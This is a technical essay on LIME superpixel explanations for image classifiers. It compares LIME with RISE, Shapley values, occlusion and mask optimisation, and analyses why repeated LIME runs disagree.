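Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on Google's Inception network with a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. The network's top three classes were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. For each class, they set K to 10, showed the superpixels with positive coefficients and greyed out the rest. The explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. They attributed the mistake to this similarity, which they considered a sensible reason, and wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier". Each explanation took around ten minutes, and the package's to-do list later described the paper's image explanations as too slow.

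Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a second example in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an article for a general audience. Inception classified a picture of a frog holding a heart as most probably "tree frog", followed by "pool table" and "balloon". The explanation for "tree frog" centred on the frog's face. They attribute "pool table" to the frog's eyes and hands, which resemble billiard balls on green cloth, and "balloon" to the red heart.

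These examples show an advantage of fitting each class separately, since LIME can point to different evidence for each competing answer. But Ribeiro and colleagues judge the results by whether they look natural to people, which tests plausibility. They don't report, for instance, whether hiding the fretboard alone lowers the probability of "electric guitar". They do test faithfulness by checking whether LIME recovers features known to matter, but only on text classifiers.

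### What Ribeiro and colleagues conceded

The paper acknowledges two limits. One is that describing an image by its superpixels can miss a property of the whole image, such as the sepia tone that leads a classifier to label a photograph "retro". LIME's explanation of such a classifier would depend on what replaces the hidden superpixels. Replacing them with their mean colours would preserve the sepia tone in every perturbed image, so the output would hardly change and all the coefficients would be close to zero. Replacing them with neutral grey would remove some of the tone with each hidden superpixel, probably spreading small positive coefficients across the whole picture. A user could not tell from either result that the classifier responds to the overall tone.

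The other limit comes from the linear surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that it may not be able to explain the classifier faithfully if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image. They suggest reporting the local fit to the user, or using it to choose between linear models and other families. They left that choice to future work because linear explanations had worked well for them.

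The package computes R² for each surrogate but doesn't show it in the standard picture, so users have to look it up. This R² somewhat overstates the quality of the fit, because it is calculated on the same perturbed images used to fit the surrogate. With 100 coefficients and 1,000 images, R² would be about 0.1 even if the outputs were pure noise.

The paper describes the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" on the grounds that π_x weights the samples, so those far from the image count for little. This argument requires some samples to be close to the image and others far away. It therefore offers little support for the default code, where nearly all the samples are about equally far from the image and have similar weights.

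## What do the scores measure, and how do they compare with RISE and Shapley values?

Because LIME's default weights vary so little, its coefficients have a simple meaning. Garreau and Mardaoui first proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of perturbed images grows, although the number of images their proof requires rises steeply with the number of superpixels. These limits depend on the classifier, the photograph, the superpixels, the replacement value and the kernel width, but not on the random seed.

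They then found a formula for the limits, ignoring the small ridge penalty. Let z_j be the mask's entry for superpixel j and E an average over all random masks, with f and π as before. The limit for superpixel j is

β_j = (1/c) · { σ₁ E[π f] + σ₂ E[π z_j f] + σ₃ · (sum of E[π z_k f] over the other superpixels k) }

The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width. Each term contains the classifier's output only to the first power, so the coefficients are linear in the model. For example, averaging the probabilities from two networks also averages their LIME coefficients. But the softmax that converts a network's class scores into probabilities is not linear, so LIME may rank regions differently depending on which of the two outputs it explains.

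### The coefficients under a wide kernel

As the kernel width grows, every weight approaches 1, and the constants approach c = 1/4, σ₁ = −1/2, σ₂ = 1 and σ₃ = 0. The formula shrinks to

β_j = 4 · (E[z_j f] − ½ E[f])

Each superpixel is visible in half of the masks, so E[z_j f] is half the average output over the masks that keep superpixel j. This gives

β_j = 2 · (E[f | j visible] − E[f])

In words, take the average output over the masks that keep the superpixel, subtract the average over all masks, and double the result. The overall average lies halfway between the average with the superpixel visible and the average with it hidden, so doubling gives the full distance between those two:

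β_j = E[f | j visible] − E[f | j hidden]

A LIME coefficient is therefore the difference that showing a superpixel makes on average, when coin tosses decide which other superpixels are visible.

The dog photograph with eight masks confirms this. The average probability is 0.925 for the four masks that keep the face and 0.3125 for the four that hide it. The difference is 0.61, which matches the face's coefficient in the regression with equal weights. The same calculation gives −0.09 for the ball, from averages of 0.57 and 0.67, and 0.04 for the lawn, from averages of 0.64 and 0.60.

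The LIME package's default kernel gives only slightly more weight to images close to the original, so the formula for an infinitely wide kernel is a good approximation of what the package estimates.

### Two models with known answers

Garreau and Mardaoui also calculated the coefficients for simple models in which the important pixels are obvious. One model, a shape detector for greyscale images, outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose LIME paints hidden superpixels black, so that hiding any part of the shape makes the output 0. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), because showing one changes the output only when the other p − 1 are all visible, and each of those is visible half the time.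 Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with the default 1,000 perturbed images, gave coefficients close to these predictions.

Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly among the superpixels, but the coefficients add up to 1 only when p is 1 or 2. With three superpixels they add up to 3/4. With ten, each is about 0.002 and the total is 0.02, although the detector still depends entirely on those ten regions. A small coefficient may therefore mean that a region hardly matters, or that it is one of many that the model depends on together. The coefficients also depend on how the image is segmented. If the shape lies in one superpixel except for a few pixels in a neighbouring one, both superpixels get 1/2.

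The other model is linear. It multiplies each pixel value x_u by a fixed number λ_u and adds up the results. If r_u is the replacement value at that pixel, the coefficient of a superpixel is

β_j = sum of λ_u · (x_u − r_u) over the pixels u in superpixel j

For a linear model, the coefficients don't depend on the kernel width, so it makes no difference how local the explanation is. They still depend on the replacement value. In one test, Garreau and Mardaoui gave the largest λ values to the lower right corner of a handwritten digit and used black as the replacement. The superpixel there was already black, so its coefficient was zero. By default, the package replaces each superpixel with its mean colour. If the model gives every pixel in a superpixel the same λ, the differences from the mean cancel out and the coefficient is zero, however large λ is.

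With a linear model, hiding a region changes the output by the same amount whatever else is visible. LIME, occlusion and Shapley values therefore give the same scores if they use the same regions and replacement value. Under those conditions, they can disagree only when the effect of one region depends on which others are visible.

### Resemblance to integrated gradients

A network is not linear, but it may be roughly linear between a photograph and a copy with every superpixel replaced. Garreau and Mardaoui used this approximation to predict LIME's coefficients without running LIME. They blended the photograph into the replaced copy in 20 steps, computed the gradient of the output at each step, and put each pixel's average gradient in place of λ_u in the formula above. For each superpixel, the result is the sum of its pixels' scores from an attribution method called integrated gradients.

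They compared the top five superpixels from the two methods on 1,000 images for each network. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share three of their five superpixels have an index of 0.43, and random choice would give about 0.05. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same images. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3.

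LIME's scores closely resemble those from integrated gradients for small networks, but only loosely for the larger ones, where Garreau and Mardaoui found that the two methods often picked neighbouring superpixels. Some of the remaining difference may be noise from LIME's random masks. The resemblance also depends on the model being smooth. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients would give zero for every superpixel while LIME might not. Where integrated gradients approximates LIME well, it needs 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 runs of the network.

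### RISE: averaging instead of regression

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dropped the surrogate model altogether. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) scores each pixel by the classifier's average output over the random masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(pixel) = E[f | pixel visible]

The RISE score is the first term inside the brackets of the wide-kernel formula. LIME then subtracts the overall average and doubles the result, which doesn't change the order of the scores. With the same regions and masks, RISE and wide-kernel LIME would therefore rank the regions identically. In the dog example, RISE would give the face 0.93, the lawn 0.64 and the ball 0.57.

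RISE's scores are harder to read, though. A region with no effect would score 0.62, the average over all eight masks, so readers need to know that average to see that the ball counts against "dog". Covert and colleagues describe the difference in terms of game theory. RISE averages the model's output over the masks that include a feature, while the Banzhaf value, devised to measure voting power, also subtracts the average over the masks that leave it out. Wide-kernel LIME returns the Banzhaf value exactly.

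In practice, RISE also uses different masks. It avoids superpixels, which Petsiuk and colleagues argue may not match the regions that the network relies on. Hiding pixels independently would not work either, because small scattered changes can cause large swings in a network's output, and there would be far too many possible masks. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a small grid of random ones and zeros, much coarser than the image.
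2. Enlarge it to slightly more than the size of the image, interpolating smoothly so that the mask contains values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut out a piece the size of the image at a random offset, and multiply the image by it. Pixels where the mask is low become dark.

RISE then multiplies each mask by the classifier's output for the masked image, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of masks and by their average value. Masks that leave the output high contribute more, so the pixels they keep stand out. In one example, a ResNet50 network detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may have contained few black sheep. As with LIME's guitar example, this explanation is plausible but based on one picture. Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced deletion and insertion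 scores, two automatic tests of faithfulness.

### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

Shapley values also measure the difference that showing a region makes, but they average it in another way. Suppose one starts with a fully replaced image and reveals its d regions one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when it appears:

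φ_j = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of regions that leaves out j, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible. The Banzhaf value averages the same differences, weighting every set S equally.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one removes the penalty on complexity and changes the weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a mask with s visible regions the weight

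π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from d. When s is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must then match the classifier exactly on the fully replaced image and on the intact one, so the scores add up to the difference between those two outputs. LIME has no such constraint, which is why its surrogate could predict a probability of 1.1 in the earlier face-or-tail example.

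KernelSHAP's weights are almost the reverse of those LIME uses in practice. With 100 regions, the masks that show only one region have a combined weight of 1, as do the masks that hide only one. The masks that show 50 have a combined weight of only 0.04, although there are about 10²⁹ of them. Rashid and colleagues point out that LIME mostly draws masks that show about half the regions, which matter least to a Shapley value. KernelSHAP is still no more local than LIME, because it gives an image with only one region left as much weight as an image with only one region missing. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 precursor of KernelSHAP, reported that replacing LIME's kernel with this one significantly changed how the regression assigned credit for non-linear effects.

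Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by showing that no other additive scores satisfy local accuracy, consistency and a third condition that all the methods in question already meet. Local accuracy means that the scores and the intercept add up to the model's output. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's weights heuristic and conclude that LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

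This is a strong argument for anyone who needs the scores to add up. It is less clear whether one needs that, and Covert and colleagues, who prefer Shapley values, accept that the choice may depend on the use. The Banzhaf value has a competing property. If two regions are merged, the merged region gets the sum of their scores. Both Shapley values and wide-kernel LIME scores still depend on how the image is segmented. Suppose a classifier needs both the face and the tail. Both methods give each region 1/2. Now suppose the segmentation cuts the face into two pieces, and the classifier needs both pieces as well as the tail. Each of the three regions gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so the face's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Wide-kernel LIME gives each region 1/4, so the face's total stays at 1/2, but the tail's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

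Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise, and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 people divided a 5-dollar profit among three men when the profit depended only on the best man's result. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method, DeepLIFT. Because the participants knew the rule, the experiment tested more than whether an explanation looks plausible. But LIME with equal weights would have given the Shapley values in both cases (1 for each symptom, and 3, 2 and 0 dollars for the men). The result is therefore evidence against the kernel that LIME used, but it does not show whether Shapley values are better than a plain average over all combinations.

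### Three regions, needed together or separately

Covert and colleagues show that the same regression can produce occlusion scores. If it gives weight only to the intact image and the copies with one region hidden, each coefficient is the drop in output when that region alone is hidden. If it instead gives weight only to the image with every region hidden and the copies with one region visible, each coefficient measures what that region contributes on its own.

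Suppose two classifiers look only at a dog's face, tail and paws. The "and" classifier outputs 1 if all three are visible and 0 otherwise. The "or" classifier outputs 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Both output 1 for the intact photograph and 0 when all three regions are hidden.

Let q be the chance that each of the other two regions is visible when the face appears. In the "and" classifier, the face changes the output only if the tail and the paws are both visible, with probability q². In the "or" classifier, it changes the output only if both are hidden, with probability (1 − q)². Occlusion corresponds to q = 1, because everything else in the photograph is visible. Wide-kernel LIME corresponds to q = 1/2. Rashid and colleagues quote a formula from game theory that gives a Shapley value as the average over all values of q from 0 to 1, which is 1/3 for both q² and (1 − q)².

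| Method | Value of q | Score of each region, "and" | Score of each region, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values | average over 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Showing one region alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LIME and Shapley values give the two classifiers identical scores, even though covering the face ruins one prediction and leaves the other unchanged. This doesn't depend on having three regions. Hiding a region in the "and" classifier has the same effect as showing it in the "or" classifier, with the outputs reversed, so the two formulas swap when q becomes 1 − q. Any method that treats q and 1 − q alike must therefore give both classifiers the same scores.

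With the LIME package's own kernel and 100 superpixels, the scores would be about 0.26 and 0.24. That difference is about as large as the random error in a single run of 1,000 images, so it would be of little use. The R² of the local fit doesn't distinguish the classifiers either, as it is 0.43 for both. The intercepts differ, at −0.25 for "and" and 0.50 for "or", but the standard picture doesn't show them. KernelSHAP has an intercept of 0 in both cases.

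Occlusion separates the two classifiers, but it has the same faults here as with two regions. Its scores for "and" add up to 3, although the output is 1, and its map for "or" is flat.

In the "and" classifier, RISE scores each relevant region 1/4 and an irrelevant patch of lawn 1/8. In the "or" classifier, it scores a relevant region 1 and the lawn 7/8. The gap is 1/8 in both cases, so a heatmap scaled from the lowest score to the highest would look the same for both classifiers.

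The kernel width determines where LIME falls between two of these rows. Tan and colleagues prove that, with the Euclidean kernel they use, weighting the images is equivalent to leaving them unweighted and raising the chance that each superpixel is visible. A kernel width of 1 raises that chance to 0.73, which would give scores of 0.53 for "and" and 0.07 for "or". A narrower kernel brings LIME closer to occlusion and makes it more likely to overlook regions that can substitute for one another.

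Shapley values lose more information than LIME in one respect. A third classifier, which needs any two of the three regions, also gives each region a Shapley value of 1/3, because the regions are interchangeable and the scores must add up to 1. Wide-kernel LIME gives 1/2. Three numbers cannot fully describe a model's behaviour on eight masks, so each method discards some information, and the choice between them depends on which information one needs to keep.

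### Searching for the mask

Another way to handle combinations is to look for one particularly informative mask instead of averaging over many. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser choose which parts of the image to hide. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel as it is and 0 replaces it completely. In what they call the deletion game, the optimiser minimises

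λ · (total amount hidden) + f(image altered by m)

The first term keeps the hidden area small, and the second lowers the class score. The goal of the preservation game is instead to find the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else is hidden.

The two games distinguish the "and" and "or" classifiers that LIME and Shapley values confuse. Deleting any one region changes the "and" classifier's answer, but preserving the answer requires all three. With "or", any one region is enough to preserve the answer, and all three must be deleted to change it. But the mask doesn't show that the optimiser could have chosen a different region. If it keeps only the face, the tail and paws will look irrelevant. Covert and colleagues raise this as a general weakness of methods that select a set of features.

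The answer also depends on λ, the penalty for changing a pixel. If each of the three regions counts as one unit of area, deleting all three adds a penalty of 3λ and lowers the output by 1, so when λ is above 1/3, the best mask for the "or" classifier hides nothing. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this trade-off by fixing the area of the mask in advance and searching for the mask of that size that maximises the output. It then looks for the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen level.

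Fong and Vedaldi found the mask by gradient descent in 300 steps, compared with the 5,000 samples they cite for LIME. They describe their method as model-agnostic, but it requires access to the model's gradients. The optimiser can also lower the score without removing the object. In one photograph, it did so by drawing intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. To make this less likely, they made the mask coarse and smooth, shifted it slightly at random during the search, and usually replaced masked areas with a blurred version of the image.

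The resulting masks are easy to check because each one implies a specific prediction about an altered image. For a photograph of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi covered the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Covering the area chosen by their mask sharply reduced it. The comparison favours their method by design, since it searches for whatever lowers the score most, but it does show that the bumper was not supporting the prediction.

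On real photographs, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the deletion game usually produced sparser masks than the preservation game, so it took fewer pixels to destroy the evidence for a class than to maintain it. The "and" classifier behaves the same way, but the result is still compatible with Shitole and colleagues' finding that a fifth of a photograph is often sufficient, because the deletion game can remove a few pixels from every sufficient region at once. Some of the deleted pixels may also be loopholes like the swirls on the cup.

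### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. It argues that the question of which explanation is correct is usually badly posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent and which altered inputs count. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

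The "and" classifier supports this view. Scores of 1, 1/4 and 1/3 for the dog's face are all correct because they measure different things. The first is the effect of the face when everything else is visible, the second is its effect when half of everything else is visible, and the third is its average effect as the image fills up. More computation would not make the scores agree.

Maps sometimes disagree because one is inaccurate. A LIME run with too few images can give scores far from the values it would converge to with more. Published comparisons also tend to change several things at once. If one map uses grey squares and the other uses superpixels filled with their mean colours, the maps may differ because of the regions or the replacement value rather than the weights.

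When those choices are the same, a disagreement between LIME and occlusion can be informative. A region with a clearly positive LIME coefficient and an occlusion score near zero probably has substitutes elsewhere in the image. If a region's occlusion score is much higher than its LIME coefficient, the network probably needs it in combination with other regions. For some purposes, only one of the scores is relevant. A radiologist who suspects that a network relies on a label in the corner of an X-ray can use occlusion to test whether the diagnosis would survive without the label. Testing whether the label alone would be enough to produce the diagnosis requires hiding everything else.

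## Why do two runs of LIME on the same image disagree?

Ribeiro and colleagues gave no measurement to support their claim that weighting the perturbed images makes LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". In later measurements, agreement between runs ranges from poor to very good, depending on the kernel, the number of superpixels and how the researchers scored it.

Two runs of LIME with different seeds disagree because they sample different masks, so the network receives different images. The network itself adds no randomness. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the package's segmentation algorithm divided their photographs into about 60 superpixels on average. Sixty superpixels allow 2^60 masks, about 10^18, and LIME samples 1,000 of them.

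Each run of LIME fits its linear model to a different random sample of masks. Regions of the image interact in a real network, so the outputs scatter around the best linear fit, and different samples give different coefficients. If the output were an exact weighted sum of the visible superpixels, almost any 1,000 masks would lead to the same coefficients.

### The standard error of a coefficient

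When all perturbed images have equal weight, a LIME coefficient is the average output with the superpixel visible minus the average output with it hidden. Each average covers about n/2 of the n images. Let s be the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs around the surrogate's predictions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would converge to, is then s/√(n/2) for each average. For the difference between them it is

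SE = √(s²/(n/2) + s²/(n/2)) = 2s/√n

Suppose s is 0.2 and n is 1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.013. Suppose also that two superpixels have true scores of 0.03 and 0.02, meaning the scores they would approach as the number of masks grew without limit. If their errors are independent, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of √2 × 0.013, or 0.018, which is larger than the true difference of 0.01. The superpixel with the lower true score will get the higher estimate in about 29% of runs.

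| Perturbed images | Standard error of a coefficient | Runs that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.033 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 4% |

Halving the error takes four times as many perturbed images. The default number varies widely between packages. The LIME code in Xplique, a library from the research group DEEL, draws 150, while DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the LIME package, draws 5,000.

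The formula also gives an upper limit on the noise. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so s cannot exceed 0.5, and the standard error cannot exceed about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 images. A region with a coefficient of 0.61, like the dog's face in the earlier example, will keep its rank in every run. Noise matters for regions with small coefficients, and in a photograph with 60 superpixels, most coefficients may be small.

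Repeatability also depends on how well the linear model fits locally. The residual spread equals the standard deviation of the outputs times √(1 − R²), so when outputs vary equally widely, a worse fit means noisier coefficients.

### Why the top five looks worse than the scores

Suppose the dog's face has a true score of 0.30 and the other 59 superpixels have true scores of zero. Every run will rank the face first. The other estimates will scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.013, and the largest of the 59 will typically reach 0.03 by chance.

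The default picture highlights the five superpixels with the highest positive coefficients. One is the face, and the other four are whichever irrelevant superpixels happened to score highest in that run. Two such pictures would have an average Jaccard index of only 0.15, even though both runs measured nearly every score to within about 0.03. Because of the cut-off, a difference of 0.001 between the fifth and sixth superpixels is enough to determine which one is highlighted.

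A user can't tell from the explanation image that another run might give a different result. According to the LIME documentation, the fitting function returns the coefficients, the intercept, R² and the surrogate's prediction for the intact image, but not standard errors.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Garreau and Mardaoui's proof that the coefficients converge includes a number of images that is always sufficient. For a classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out the ridge penalty, that number is

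n = C · ε⁻² · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η)

Here d is the number of superpixels, ν is the kernel width and C is a constant. With at least this many images, the total error is below ε with probability at least 1 − η. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients.

At the default width of 0.25, the factor e^(4/ν²) is e^64, or about 6 × 10^27. With 60 superpixels, a permitted total error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a requirement of roughly 10^43 images, leaving out the constant. The standard error above suggests that about 1,000 would typically be enough, because 60 errors of 0.013 each combine to a total of √60 × 0.013, or 0.1.

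The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at practical sample sizes. It does show that the coefficients converge to a limit as the sample size grows, and the formulas for what LIME's scores measure depend on that limit. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their error bound is loose when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow.

Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for their version of the kernel, with an extra factor of 2^(8d) in the main text and 2^(4d) in the appendix. With only 20 superpixels, the smaller factor is already about 10^24. They derive a much lower sample size for their own variant of LIME and conclude that LIME converges exponentially more slowly. The comparison can't establish this, because both sample sizes are only proven to be sufficient, and a loose proof can give a number far larger than LIME needs. Experiments provide better evidence for their view.

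### A kernel that leaves one image

Tan and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions of two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer, on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. They ran it on each photograph with ten seeds, keeping the superpixels fixed, and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from each pair of runs. With a kernel width of 0.25, the average Jaccard index for ResNet18 was about 0.4 even after more than 2,000 perturbed images, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. For one photograph, the index stayed below 0.4 even with 16,384 perturbed images. R² was close to zero.

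Two lists of 20 superpixels chosen at random would have an index of about 0.2 if the photograph had 60 superpixels, and about 0.33 if it had 40. An index of 0.4 is therefore not far above chance.

Tan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. Their formula uses the squared Euclidean (L2) distance between masks, which equals the number of hidden superpixels. At a width of 0.25, an image with half of its d superpixels hidden gets a weight of exp(−8d), compared with about 0.5 under the package's cosine distance.

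According to the appendix, Tan and colleagues set the distance to L2, citing the 2016 paper's recommendation for images, and kept the package's width of 0.25. That width suits cosine distances, which never exceed 1, but L2 distances between masks can reach √d. The experiments therefore used a combination of settings that isn't the package's default, although one caption attributes the instability to "the default parameter".

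With 60 superpixels and 2,000 random masks, the least altered image typically hides about 17 superpixels. Under the L2 formula, its weight is around 10⁻¹¹⁸. The intact image has a weight of 1, so the regression effectively has a single data point, which isn't enough to determine which regions matter. The penalty pushes all the coefficients almost to zero, so the surrogate predicts nearly the same value for every mask. This is why R² is near zero, so the low R² is not evidence that a linear model would fit these networks badly.

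The coefficients still have an order, and software will still display the largest. In this regime, with the package's ridge regression, the coefficient of superpixel j is approximately

β_j ≈ sum of π(z) · [f(x) − f(z)] over the perturbed images z that hide superpixel j

Each additional hidden superpixel divides an image's weight by e^16, or nearly nine million, so the one or two least altered images account for almost all of the total weight. If the classifier's output dropped for those images, the superpixels hidden in them will rank highest. A different random seed produces different images and therefore a different ranking.

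Tan and colleagues also removed the weights and the penalty in turn. At narrow widths, removing the weights made LIME more stable, but removing the penalty helped only slightly. This supports their diagnosis about the weights and suggests that the penalty is a lesser problem. DEEL warns of the same danger in Xplique's documentation. It sets the width to 45 for Euclidean distances and notes that a badly scaled width can push all similarities close to 0, "leading to poor performance or NaN values" (NaN means "not a number", the result of a failed calculation).

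### Do the weights reduce noise?

A standard way to measure the cost of unequal weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With the package's cosine kernel and 60 superpixels, 1,000 images have an effective sample size of about 950, so the standard error is only 2 or 3% higher than with equal weights. With the L2 kernel at the same width, the effective sample size is about one. DIANNA's wrapper has a default width of 25, which makes the weights nearly equal, so its 5,000 images have an effective sample size of almost exactly 5,000.

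Giving distant images less weight normally adds noise, because it leaves fewer images to average over. This is largely the opposite of what Ribeiro and colleagues argue. Weighting could reduce noise if the linear surrogate fit the distant images worst, but the default sampling makes nearly all the images about equally distant.

Tan and colleagues' results for one variant of LIME are a better guide to the default package than their headline figure. In this variant, the kernel changes how often each superpixel is visible, and all images have equal weight. At a kernel width of 5, each superpixel is visible with a probability of 0.51. The default package's weights have almost the same effect, because they raise the average share of visible superpixels from 50% to about 51%.

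For this variant, the top-20 Jaccard index on ImageNet was 0.49 with 128 images, 0.55 with 256, 0.61 with 512 and 0.66 with 1,024. At 0.66, two lists of 20 share about 16 superpixels. If the package behaves similarly, its default settings are considerably more repeatable than 0.4 suggests, but a user who reran an explanation would still see about four of the 20 superpixels replaced.

### When the outputs bunch together

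Dividing a photograph into more superpixels usually makes each score smaller. Suppose that hiding a whole dog lowers the output by 0.6 and that the effects of its parts add up. If the dog covers ten equally important superpixels, each has a true score of 0.06, but if it covers 40, the score falls to 0.015, barely more than the standard error of 0.013 in the example above.

Rashid and colleagues describe a more severe failure, which they found with the hyena photograph. The outputs bunch together, so the regression has almost no variation to explain.

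To detect this, they calculated two quantities. The range coverage is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outputs, divided by the probability for the intact image. If that probability is 0.90 and the central 98% of outputs lie between 0.02 and 0.08, the range coverage is about 0.07. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of an image's LIME coefficients divided by their mean. A value near zero means all the superpixels have almost the same coefficient.

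They tested 150 ImageNet photographs, dividing each into about 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and running LIME ten times at each setting. Some photographs scored low on both measures, and their maps did not pick out any region. In the worst examples, with 200 superpixels, almost all the outputs were close to zero.

Outputs can also cluster at the top of the range. When Rashid and colleagues filled each hidden part of a bird photograph with its mean colour, most of the outputs remained high. When they used black instead, the outputs covered the whole range.

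The "and" classifier shows how bunching makes runs disagree. Suppose it outputs 1 only when ten particular superpixels are all visible, and 0 otherwise. Each random mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing all ten. In about 38% of runs, none of the 999 random masks shows all ten, so only the intact image gets an output of 1. Since every superpixel is visible in the intact image, the regression gives all of them roughly the same small positive score, including those on the lawn.

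In other runs, one random mask also happens to show all ten superpixels that matter. Every patch of lawn visible in that mask then scores about as high as those ten, and the remaining patches score about zero, so that one mask determines which patches of lawn look important.

Neither of Rashid and colleagues' quantities measures repeatability directly. The coefficient of variation describes the contrast within one map, and it can be large even when the scores are pure noise, because noise that averages close to zero gives a small denominator. They also published heatmaps averaged over ten runs, which hides differences between the runs. Their results show that the problem varies between photographs. When the outputs covered enough of the range, the default sampling and their alternative, which also draws lightly and heavily masked images, gave similar explanations.

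### A measurement of 0.889

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, reported much better agreement. They explained the InceptionV3 network's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, running LIME ten times on each with the same superpixels and the package's default settings. They also tested two variants that fill hidden regions with generated content instead of the mean colour. Their own method, LILI, uses the image generator LaMa, and the older LIME-G uses another, DeepFill.

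For each photograph, they took the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign, and measured how consistently the ten runs ranked them. Their measure was Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(k³ − k)]

Here m is the number of runs and k is the number of superpixels ranked. S is the sum of the squared differences between each superpixel's total rank over all the runs and the average of these totals. W is 1 if all the runs agree on the order and averages 1/m, here 0.1, if the rankings are random. The last column below gives the average rank correlation between two runs, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

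| Method | Replacement value | Mean W | Standard deviation between photographs | Average correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| LILI | LaMa fill | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill fill | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 |

Lindl and colleagues suggest that generated fills make LIME less repeatable because the content painted into one region depends on which other regions are hidden. A region's mean colour stays the same whichever others are hidden. With generated fills, the same superpixel can therefore have a different effect in different perturbed images. This probably increases the residual spread s, and with it the standard error of the coefficients, even if each perturbed image looks more natural.

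### Reconciling 0.4 with 0.889

Both figures can be correct, partly because the two studies used different kernels. Lindl and colleagues kept the default cosine distance, under which nearly all the perturbed images contribute to the fit, while almost none contribute under Tan and colleagues' L2 setting. A variant that Tan and colleagues tested with nearly equal weights reached 0.66 on the same top-20 measure, so the kernel may explain much of the gap.

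The measures also compare different sets of superpixels. Lindl and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how well the runs agreed on the order of ten superpixels, which they selected by averaging over all the runs. Those ten have the strongest scores, which noise affects least. A superpixel that reaches the top ten by luck in one run is unlikely to have a high average, so it is usually left out. But the top-20 Jaccard index counts every superpixel that enters a run's top 20 by luck as a disagreement.

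In an invented example, a photograph has 60 superpixels. Ten have true scores rising in equal steps from 0.04 to 0.148, and the other 50 have true scores of zero. If the standard error is again 0.013, any two neighbours in the ranking of those ten swap places in about a quarter of runs. Superpixels far apart in the ranking almost never swap, so Kendall's W for the ten is still about 0.9.

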